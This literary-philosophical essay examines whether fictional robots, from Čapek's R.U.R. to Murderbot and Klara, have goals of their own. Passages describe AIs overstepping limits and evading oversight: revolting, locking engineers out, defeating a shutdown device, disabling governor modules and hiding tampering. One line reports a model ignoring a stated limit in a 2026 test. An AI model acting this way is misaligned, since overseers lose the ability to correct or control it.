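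In R.U.R., one of the altered robots, Radius, smashes some statues and tells Helena that he doesn't want a master and would like to be master over people. He asks her to send him to the stamping mill. But when Gall describes what the mill will do to him, Radius trembles and his heart flutters, and Gall decides that Radius is no longer really a robot.

The robots then revolt, and the managers argue about why. Gall blames his alterations. Busman, the business manager, works out that only one robot in a million has them. He blames the number of robots instead, saying that customers ordered so many that the robots were bound to become stronger than people. This explains why the revolt succeeds, but not why any robot wants to revolt. Gall's alterations explain Radius's behavior, but the millions of ordinary robots who follow him don't have them. Perhaps most of these robots never acquire a new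 goal. Governments had already armed robots and ordered them to kill. In their leaflets, the rebels order robots to kill everyone and then go back to work, and an ordinary robot might obey this as it would any other order.

In a fuller translation of Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the robots themselves say that they used to be machines but that "pain and horror" gave them a soul. If they mean the pain that Gall introduced, the company made enemies of its robots by trying to reduce damage to them.

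Radius's wish to rule is a new goal, since nobody built him to have it. He also endorses it, saying that people do nothing except talk and give orders. He learned some of its content from people. Helena had put him in charge of the library, and he later tells the last surviving human that anyone who wants to be like people must kill and dominate, and should "read history". But no human's intentions make it his goal, so it also seems to be underived.

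After winning their revolt, the robots in R.U.R. keep working. In a year they mine a billion tons of coal and run nine million spindles day and night, until they have no room for what they have made. They thought it was for future generations, but Helena has burned the only instructions for making robots, so there won't be any. The robots are still doing the work their masters gave them, although they have got rid of the masters and the work no longer does anyone any good.

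The ending concerns two of Gall's robots, Primus and another Helena, who has never been any use for work. She asks Primus what she is for. He doesn't know, but he tells her that she is beautiful. Alquist, the last human, tests them by saying he will dissect one of them, and each offers to go in the other's place. Sulla would have gone to be dissected in the first act, but she would have lost nothing she cared about. Primus and Helena have something to lose and will give it up for each other, which is much better evidence that they have ends of their own.

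Alquist lets the two robots go and calls them Adam and Eve. In the fuller translation he also tells them that they will be husband and wife, and reads aloud the verse from Genesis about being fruitful and multiplying. The ending gives the robots an attachment unrelated to work, but Alquist immediately assigns it a purpose, which is to continue life on Earth. Helena had asked what she was for, and it isn't clear that she would have chosen this answer.

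### A robot that does its job for another reason

Isaac Asimov was tired of stories about robots that destroy their makers. He called the fear of such robots the "Frankenstein complex". According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, he saw this fear as ignorance and superstition, backed by the interests of the rich and powerful. In his story "Reason" (1941), a robot rejects everything people tell him about his purpose, and no harm comes of it.

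Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, look after a space station that beams energy to the planets. A new robot, QT-1 or "Cutie", is supposed to coordinate the other robots there. Cutie doesn't believe that the engineers built him. According to LitCharts, he argues that people are makeshift and inefficient, and that no being can create another superior to itself. He concludes that the station's energy converter, which he calls the Master, created him, and that Earth and the stars don't exist. Powell and Donovan try to convince him by assembling a robot in front of him, but he replies that they only put together parts the Master had made. The other robots join his religion and stop taking orders from people.

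Then an electron storm threatens to push the beam off target and burn inhabited parts of the Earth. Cutie won't let the engineers near the controls. He keeps the instruments at the readings he believes the Master requires, and the beam stays exactly on target.

Cutie's goal now differs from his function. His function is still to help send energy to Earth, because his makers built him for that and he does it well. His goal is apparently to serve the Master by keeping the readings steady, since he doesn't believe Earth exists. During the storm, keeping the readings steady also keeps Earth safe, just as getting the coin and running to the right always led to the same place in CoinRun's training levels. The two would no longer go together if a dial were faulty, because someone who cared about Earth would ignore the dial once they noticed the beam drifting, while someone who cared only about the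 reading would not.

In the version that Asimov collected in *I, Robot* (1950), Powell suggests instead that the First Law makes Cutie keep people away from the beam, whether he knows this or not. Asimov's Three Laws require robots to protect people first, obey them second and preserve themselves third, and Powell thinks that Cutie controls the beam better than people can. If Powell is right, Cutie's goal of protecting people isn't new, and the Master is only his mistaken explanation of what he is doing. The faulty dial would help to test this too, but no dial fails in the story.

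If Powell is wrong, serving the Master is a new goal. It doesn't look borrowed, since the engineers keep telling Cutie what the station is for without changing his aim. He also endorses it. He starts from the premise that he exists because he thinks, and *Rationalism vs. Empiricism*, a university teaching page, quotes his boast that "I accept nothing on authority." But his endorsement counts for little, because he rejected the engineers' story as unreasonable yet explains away every piece of evidence against his own.

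Powell and Donovan decide to leave the robot alone because he does the job perfectly. That makes sense as long as following the Master's wishes always keeps the Earth safe.

### Machines that never disobey

In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard describes science fiction as a kind of dialogue in which authors comment on one another's stories, and gives Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" as an example. Čapek's robots turn against people and Asimov's Cutie ignores them, while Williamson's machines, the humanoids, do what their maker built them to do.

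The humanoids' name plates carry their directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." In the original text in *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947), Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids, walks into a new showroom and finds that the humanoids run it themselves. One of them offers him a free trial, gives him a brochure showing tired women before and after they acquire a humanoid, and tells him that it is time to discuss closing his business. It also says that the humanoids have eliminated unhappiness on many other planets.

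The humanoids keep their promises. But almost anything people enjoy can hurt them, so the machines end up forbidding whatever is "dangerous, exciting, or new" (Kirkus Reviews, *The Humanoids*). Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be their inventor. According to Writing Atlas's *With Folded Hands*, a summary of the story, the two men build a device to switch off the directive remotely, but it fails. The humanoids then treat Sledge in hospital and tell him that a brain tumour had made him believe he was their creator. Underhill finally accepts their service and folds his hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

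The humanoids don't need a new goal to do any of this. "Obey" and "guard from harm" conflict whenever someone wants to do something risky, and the humanoids always put safety first. Suppose kitchen knives injure one cook in ten thousand each year. A person would weigh that against the pleasure of cooking, but the directive doesn't include pleasure, so the humanoids would take the knives away. They take over planets and defeat Sledge's device only to keep people safe. Sledge wanted people to be both safe and free, but he put only safety into words. In AISI's July 2026 test, by contrast, Mythos 5 finished the task by ignoring a limit that it could state when asked.

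The humanoids don't endorse their goal either, because nothing in the story suggests that they can examine it. Sledge deliberately made the directive impossible for anyone, even himself, to alter. In one respect, though, the goal no longer depends on him, because his machines still pursue the same outcome after he has changed his mind about what they should do.

If agency were the only question, the humanoids would have the strongest case of any machines in these stories. They make plans across many worlds, run businesses, foresee resistance and find ways around it. Radius and Cutie show their independence partly by rejecting what people tell them, but a system can be a formidable agent without rejecting anything. Williamson's story shows how a machine could be dangerous without wanting anything for itself.

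### A talent nobody planned

Asimov returned to the subject in "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), in which the Martin family owns a household robot called Andrew. The younger daughter gives him wood and a knife and asks for a pendant, and his carving is so good that her father takes him to the manufacturer. An expert there explains that the mathematics behind robot brains gives only approximate results, so accidents happen. The company would like to study Andrew, and it later designs its robots more tightly to prevent others like him. The girl's father sells Andrew's carvings and puts half of the money in an account for him.

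Andrew's talent for carving in "The Bicentennial Man" is weaker evidence of a new goal than it may seem. He made his first carving because a child asked for it, and a machine could carve beautifully without wanting to carve. Andrew says he enjoys the work, or at least that the word "enjoy" fits what happens in his brain, but he learned the word from people.

Andrew's wish to be free is much better evidence that he has goals of his own. Nobody asked him to want freedom, and his owner is hurt when he does. Andrew offers his savings for it. In court he admits that being free might not change what he does, but he thinks he would do it with more joy. The judge rules, in effect, that nobody may deny freedom to anything that can understand and want it.

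Andrew then spends more than a century trying to be recognized as human. He starts wearing clothes, writes a history of robots, moves his brain into a body that looks human and designs artificial organs that people can use too. When one approach isn't enough, he tries another.

By the end of "The Bicentennial Man", Andrew has a goal that his makers didn't give him and that he has endorsed for most of his life. An accident in the factory made it possible, but his reasons for keeping it come from living among people, much as the woman who became a doctor to please her father later had reasons of her own. He still isn't free to revise everything. Soon after the court frees him, two strangers order him to take himself apart, and the Second Law would have made him obey if the family hadn't intervened.

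In "The Bicentennial Man", the authorities' last objection to calling Andrew human is that his brain could last forever. He has a surgeon alter it so that he will die, and they declare him a man on his two-hundredth birthday. His willingness to die shows how much he wants recognition, but becoming mortal doesn't make him any more of an agent. The judge who freed him earlier had asked a better question, which was whether he could understand freedom and want it.

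### Stories about slaves and workers

Many literary scholars read these stories as being about slavery. Kevin LaGrandeur, in *Androids and Intelligent Networks in Early Modern Literature and Culture* (2013), traces "artificial slaves" back through golems and other Renaissance creations to the self-moving tools in Aristotle. Kanta Dihal's chapter *Enslaved Minds* (2020) treats fictional machine revolts, including the one in Čapek's play, as slave uprisings. Isiah Lavender III argues in *Race in American Science Fiction* (2011) that Asimov's Three Laws recall the old Southern myth of the contented slave with a kindly master.

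The texts support reading servant robots as slaves. Domin corrects Helena when she says that her town council "engaged" some robots, because robots are bought and sold. Near the end of *R.U.R.*, he says he wanted an aristocracy "nourished by millions of mechanical slaves". Andrew buys his freedom, as some enslaved Americans did, in a story that Asimov wrote for a collection marking the bicentenary of the United States. Cutie reverses the roles, arguing that robots are better than people and should therefore give the orders. *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* compares his reasoning to American exceptionalism.

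*R.U.R.* is also a play about labour. Robots put the world's workers out of their jobs, and when American workers smash the robots, people arm the robots against the workers. When the robots later rebel, their appeal to the "Robots of the world" echoes Marx and Engels's "Workers of the world, unite", and they spare Alquist because he works with his hands.

One objection to reading robots as slaves is that it assumes they are human. Slavery was monstrous because the enslaved were people, whatever their owners said, so readers who treat a robot as a slave in that sense have already assumed that it is someone who can be wronged. Joanna Bryson, who argues that robots should be slaves, points out that dehumanising something is wrong only if it is human to begin with. Fiction makes the assumption easy to miss. An actor plays the robot Sulla, so the audience sees a young woman offering to let someone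 cut her open. Čapek's robots are also artificial living creatures, which makes them poor models for a battery-powered trolley. He said in 1923 that the people in the play interested him more than the robots did.

The objection defeats one use of these readings. Slave-owners were wrong to call their slaves mere property, but it doesn't follow that hospital managers are wrong to say the same of a delivery robot, because that depends on what the robot is like.

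This problem weakens the readings less if they are taken as accounts of the owners. Domin says that "You can't kill machines" while proposing to have Sulla dissected to win an argument. He may be right about Sulla, but he would say the same about Radius, because he has no way of telling when the claim stops being true. Gall does at least examine Radius, though he does it by threatening him and using a needle. A scholar can point out that it is convenient for owners not to look closer, even before deciding what they would find.

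Williamson's story fits the slavery reading worst, since the humanoids neither suffer nor want to be free. It works better as a story about labour, in which people lose work they enjoy. Underhill likes working with his hands and once hoped to build power plants. He is worried about his business on the evening he first meets the humanoids, and he mends the screen on the kitchen door. He is whistling by the time he finishes. Before long, the humanoids won't let him use a hammer.

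## Recent fiction about robots whose task has ended or loosened

After their revolt in *R.U.R.*, Čapek's robots go on mining coal that nobody needs. Four newer books are also about robots whose work has ended or become optional. These books can help test four claims about what a machine needs to count as an agent: a new goal, freedom from enforcement, a purpose, or independence from the role its makers gave it.

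### The valet who wants a master

In Adrian Tchaikovsky's novel *Service Model* (2024), a robot valet named Charles looks after a man who hasn't left home for 2,230 days. BingeBooks' *Service Model* page reprints the opening chapter, in which Charles lays out travelling clothes every morning because of a badly worded order, and asks about the plans of the lady of the house, although there hasn't been one for seventeen years. He then notices red stains on everything he touches and traces them to his master, whose throat he cut while shaving him. Charles has a recording of the act but no record of deciding to do it.

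Charles loses his post and his name, and walks through a ruined country looking for someone to repair him and someone to serve. A stranger called the Wonk, whom he takes for a robot, renames him Uncharles and tells him he has the "Protagonist Virus", which gives robots free will. She thinks killing his master was his first free act. Uncharles rejects this, and according to SuperSummary's *Service Model* study guide, he is right that there is no such virus. A judicial AI that calls itself God had been executing the surviving rich by taking control of their robots, and it used Charles to kill his master.

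So the act that looks most like the pursuit of a new goal wasn't Uncharles's own act at all.

Uncharles's search for a master is much better evidence of agency. His makers gave him that goal, but he can be an agent without a new one, and he finds new means when the old ones fail. When one employer, Dr Washburn, captures the Wonk, Uncharles treats Washburn's instruction to "be proactive" as permission to obtain a password. As a result, she goes free and Washburn loses his position. Uncharles also turns down a post in a well-equipped bunker because nobody lives there, which suggests that he wants to serve somebody and not just perform a valet's duties.

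The ending is harder to interpret. God takes control of Uncharles again and makes him strangle the Wonk. She tears off her helmet, and he sees that she is human. He then shuts down his electronic communications, which frees him from God's control, and tells the other robots in the room to do the same. SuperSummary describes this as a decision that arises from no task or directive, but one review, *Service Model* (2025), argues that he can't give up his programming and that his solution depends on a human's intervention.

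Uncharles may break free because he cares about the Wonk or because he wants someone to serve. The scene fits both readings, since he has spent the whole book looking for a human to serve and breaks free only after discovering that she is one. To tell which is right, we would need a version of the scene in which she really was a robot. He may not even value freedom for its own sake. In a line collected on Goodreads' *Service Model Quotes* page, a character says that robots are "better able to conduct their duties" if they control their own bodies. If that is also Uncharles's reason, freedom is an instrumental goal for him.

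In the epilogue, Uncharles helps the Wonk run a new administration and looks after her, while insisting that he is only a valet. In his review, *Service Model by Adrian Tchaikovsky*, John Folk-Williams notes that the Wonk keeps pointing out Uncharles's choices and he keeps denying that he makes any. In Nautilus' *What We Misunderstand About Robots*, Tchaikovsky says that Uncharles doesn't believe he has free will because he sees himself as following a chain of priorities. On List's account that would be a mistake, since a system can follow its priorities and still choose.

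### The guard that watches television

The narrator of Martha Wells's novella *All Systems Red* (2017) is a security unit, part machine and part cloned human tissue, that a company rents out to guard people. It privately calls itself Murderbot. The company controls its units with governor modules, which punish disobedience with pain or death, and Murderbot has secretly disabled its own. People in its world expect a unit without a working module to go on a killing spree, but Murderbot has kept doing its job for about four years while consuming nearly 35,000 hours of serials, films, books and music.

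A machine may still be an agent even if a governor module enforces its obedience. Slocombe and Dennis (2021), in *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, point out that such a module could work at any of three stages. It could stop a machine from conceiving of a forbidden action, from wanting to do it, or only from doing it. A machine that couldn't conceive of disobeying would have a much narrower mind than one that wanted to disobey and couldn't.

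The governors in Wells's stories seem to work mainly at the last stage. In the second book, *Artificial Condition* (2018), a unit with a working governor wants to kill its owner, Tlacey, but can't. It sends Murderbot a package of malware with the words "Please help me" hidden inside. The unit is an agent even while the governor restrains it, because it has a goal its owner didn't give it and has found an indirect way to pursue it.

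Slocombe and Dennis notice an apparent double bind in Murderbot's history, since a unit would need some agency to find and remove the governor module that limits its agency. But this is a problem only if a governed unit has no agency at all. If the module restricts what Murderbot can do but leaves it able to want and plan, then Murderbot was already an agent when it disabled the module, and it gained freedom rather than agency.

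Murderbot remembers losing control of its systems and killing some clients. The company then gave it a new governor. "I hacked it so that it wouldn't happen again," it explains. It seems to have broken the company's most important rule partly to keep people safe, which is the job the company gave it.

Removing the enforcement makes Murderbot's goals easier to identify, because fear of the governor no longer explains what it does. Its ordinary guard duty still proves little, since it has to look obedient to avoid discovery. Situations where protecting people conflicts with looking obedient provide better evidence. Wells told Semel in *Exclusive Interview* that the plot of *All Systems Red* puts Murderbot in a position where protecting its clients might reveal that nobody controls it. In the short story "Compulsory" (2018), it drops down a mine shaft to save a worker after the control system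 has ordered it to stay put, and then has to tamper with that system to hide what it did. It says, "I sometimes do things and I'm not entirely sure why." But it took a risk to save someone when obeying would have been safer, so protecting people seems to have become an end for it.

Murderbot also has a plainly new goal, which is to watch its serials. In *Sci-fi author Martha Wells, author of the Murderbot series*, Wells says the serials give it an escape from a harsh life and teach it how people behave and how to get around in the wider world. These lessons are useful, but they aren't why Murderbot started watching.

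At the end of *All Systems Red*, Murderbot leaves its friends and the safe life they have promised it. Their society claims to give robots rights but requires units like Murderbot to have a guardian. A newsletter review, also titled *All Systems Red*, compares this to the forced guardianship of disabled people. Unlike Andrew in "The Bicentennial Man", Murderbot doesn't want to be accepted as human. Bernstein (2018) observes that most android stories follow *Pinocchio* in assuming that a nearly human machine would want this. Murderbot admits to having "no idea of what I wanted to do", but it doesn't want somebody else to decide.

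### The robot that denies having a purpose

In Becky Chambers's novella *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021), factory robots became conscious, left their posts and moved to the wilderness. Centuries later, a robot called Mosscap walks out of the forest and introduces itself to Dex, a travelling monk. *Becky Chambers' Books Give Us Permission to Be Human* (2022) explains that Mosscap is "wild-built", made from the parts of earlier robots, and has never dealt with people. On Millikan's account, its parts may still have the functions they had in the factory, but Mosscap itself never had a factory job.

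Dex keeps asking why their work doesn't feel like enough. Mosscap answers that Dex is an animal and animals have no purpose. "Nothing has a purpose," it says, and "You are allowed to just live." It thinks it would be fine to spend the rest of its days in a cave watching stalagmites. Baier and Sartre denied that a maker's purpose could settle how a person should live, but Mosscap goes further and says that nobody has to do anything to justify existing.

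Mosscap's claim that "nothing has a purpose" is too sweeping if Mosscap means it literally, since kettles have purposes, but it is more plausible as a claim about lives. Even so, Mosscap itself may have a purpose. *Review of A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2023) reports that the robot community has sent it to ask what humans need, and Strange Horizons notes that this is why it offers to travel with Dex.

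Mosscap denies having a function, but it doesn't deny having goals. It can take its errand seriously without thinking that its life would be wasted if it gave up. Even watching stalagmites requires small goals, such as finding the cave and not breaking anything. A robot with no goals at all wouldn't be an agent, but an agent's goals don't all have to serve a larger one.

Davidson (2021), in *A Psalm for the Wild-Built*, draws a slightly different lesson from the book, that purpose can emerge from simply being in the world and that striving to fulfil a set purpose can lead to anger and frustration. That may be good advice for Dex, but Mosscap's position is more radical because it implies that nothing would be wrong if a purpose never emerged. Mosscap would presumably tell the hospital robot not to worry about finding another job once the pneumatic tubes were installed, though the hospital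 might disagree because it pays for the robot's electricity.

### The companion who makes her own plans

Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), never wants to leave her role. She is an Artificial Friend, a solar-powered companion for a child, and she belongs to Josie, a seriously ill fourteen-year-old. Josie's mother is considering whether Klara could learn to imitate Josie well enough to become her. But according to GPB's review, Klara decides to save Josie rather than replace her. She has come to worship the Sun, and she concludes that he might heal Josie if she makes the right offerings.

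Nobody gave Klara this belief or this plan. The belief may well be false, but false beliefs can guide action as well as true ones. The plan is a means to Josie's welfare, which is what an Artificial Friend is supposed to care about, so Klara hasn't acquired a new goal. She has contributed a judgement about what would help Josie and a way of bringing it about. A devoted nurse who argues with the doctors about treatment is still an agent, even though they disagree only about how to help the patient.

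America Magazine describes Klara's purpose as changing when she learns how ill Josie is, from looking after a growing child to comforting a girl resigned to die. But it seems that only her task changes and her goal stays the same, which would explain why comforting Josie isn't enough for her. She wants Josie to be well, and she acts on this even when the people around her expect less.

It is harder to say whether Klara endorses her devotion. The novel ends in a junkyard for discarded Artificial Friends, where she can no longer move and passes the time putting her memories in order. Diehl, in *Book Review*, finds no bitterness or protest in her, and thinks she can't name the injustice done to her. If so, she resembles Sun Probe, the spacecraft built to be glad of its own destruction. Or she might have thought about her life and judged it a good one. The Spokesman-Review's reviewer writes in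 *a robot tries to make sense of humanity* that devotion like hers "could sound preprogrammed", but thinks Ishiguro gets the tone right. Her contentment would sound much the same in either case, so to tell which is true, we would want to see how she responded to a good reason for not serving Josie.

### What a story can show

Klara is fictional, but she is still a counterexample to the claim that, by definition, an agent cannot be wholly devoted to the role it was built for. The stories of Ernie and Sun Probe also provide counterexamples, but they are only a few lines long. A novel follows its character through hundreds of pages of decisions, so a contradiction has more chances to appear.

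A reader who finds Klara believable has some evidence that the idea of her makes sense, but not proof, because readers can also follow a story about something impossible. A novelist could write movingly about a mathematician who discovers the largest prime number, although there is no such number. The reader would still have to check whether Klara's story depends on a hidden contradiction.

Stories are also good at exposing assumptions. Slocombe and Dennis use Wells's books for this, and say they aren't trying to judge whether her governor modules are accurate. One assumption Wells herself points out is that an uncontrolled unit would start killing. She thinks this belief comes mostly from guilt, because the people who enslave the units know they would want revenge if they were enslaved themselves.

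Tchaikovsky questions the assumption that an intelligent machine would resist being switched off. Uncharles accepts that a machine is about to crush him into a small cube, because this will end the tasks he can't complete. Tchaikovsky told Nautilus that an artificial mind would want not to die only if somebody told it to. He is right that the ability to reason doesn't automatically bring a fear of death. Staying in operation can still be an instrumental goal for a machine, but it isn't one for Uncharles, because he has no task he can complete.

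None of these books can show that a machine could really be like its characters. In Boomtron's *Would a Robot Love You?*, Hal Duncan calls the fictional robot "a theory of sentience", in which feeling and will emerge from mobility, flexibility and language. But a robot in a story has feelings because its author says so, so these stories don't make the theory more likely to be true. Murderbot is a particularly poor test of it because, as Wells explains in Scientific American's *We're Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*, its anxiety and depression result from its reliance on human neural tissue.

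Critics sometimes overlook that a novel can't show what real machines can do. In *Robotic Narrative, Mindreading and Kazuo Ishiguro's Klara and the Sun*, Shang concludes from Klara's efforts to understand people that machines can't fully comprehend human minds. But Ishiguro decided what Klara would miss. If he had made her more perceptive, that wouldn't have shown that real machines are more perceptive too.

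The machines in these stories also get their goals differently from current AI systems. Charles works from a queue of explicit instructions, and Murderbot's company relies on a separate device to keep it obedient. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) notes that science fiction of the previous ten years seldom portrayed machine learning. A reader who knew only these stories would expect trouble from badly worded orders and broken restraints, and would be less prepared for a program that learns the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, as in CoinRun.

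### Who tells the story

Klara tells readers what she is trying to do. *KLARA AND THE SUN*, a critical essay, notes that everything we learn about her world comes through her consciousness. Readers can doubt what she believes about the Sun, but they can't read the book in the ordinary way while doubting that she believes anything. The owners of a real companion robot would have no such account to read. If it kept going to a particular spot at sunset and leaving small objects there, they might suspect a fault in its charging software, and they would have to block the window or move the lamps to find out what it was doing.

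Readers have a little more to work out with Murderbot, which Slocombe and Dennis call an unreliable narrator because what it reports wanting often doesn't match what it does. It complains about its clients and then rescues them, so readers have to judge its goals partly from its behaviour, as an engineer would. But they only have to correct its account of its inner life, not ask whether it has one. According to Strange Horizons, readers love Murderbot for its reluctance and "begrudging care", and that affection makes them unlikely to question whether it has an inner life.

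Tchaikovsky writes about Charles in the third person, and much of the comedy comes from statements about what Charles does and doesn't compute. When a schedule is missing, Charles isn't surprised, because nobody equipped him for surprise, but he does "register a discontinuity". When his master's weekly inspections of the household robots stop, Charles feels "Nothing, of course." Yet for years afterwards, at the same time each week, he begins to set aside resources for an inspection and then stops. An engineer could find that pattern in a log but couldn't tell from the log whether Charles missed the inspections.

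The same gap appears when Uncharles talks about himself. He tells the Wonk that any mention of the murder causes "a conflict of drives and memories" that takes up a disproportionate amount of computing power. She replies that this is a long-winded way of saying it upsets him. She has translated him correctly if being upset is just having a conflict that disrupts everything else one is doing. Someone who thinks being upset has to feel like something would say she has added the feeling, which is the most important part, herself.

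This makes *Service Model* closer to what people face with a real machine, but its narration isn't neutral either. Munro (2024), in *SERVICE MODEL by Adrian Tchaikovsky (BOOK REVIEW)*, sees a "seedling of self-actualisation" beneath the stilted formality, and Tchaikovsky clearly means readers to see it. "Nothing, of course" is funny only because the reader already assumes Charles feels something. The narrator's denials also rest on weak reasoning. The narrator says Charles has never felt envy because a robot who felt envy would be no use, but machines can have useless traits, as the program that collected surplus keys did. When people ask Charles which face he would prefer to wear, he gives the manufacturer's answer that service models have no desire but to serve. The narrator adds that even this isn't a desire, "just the way that he was made", but hunger is also just the way that people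 are made, and it is still a desire.

Real machines can now produce first-person stories too. A language model could describe how the robot guarded the hospital dock in Klara's trusting voice, or as a list of items in Charles's queue. If the model is playing a character, as some researchers suggest, neither version would be a reliable report of what the robot wanted or of what the model did. The hospital's porters might well find Klara's version more touching, but they would still have to move the dock to find out what the robot was guarding. Wells told Scientific American she suspects that fictional machine minds have helped convince people that real ones already exist.
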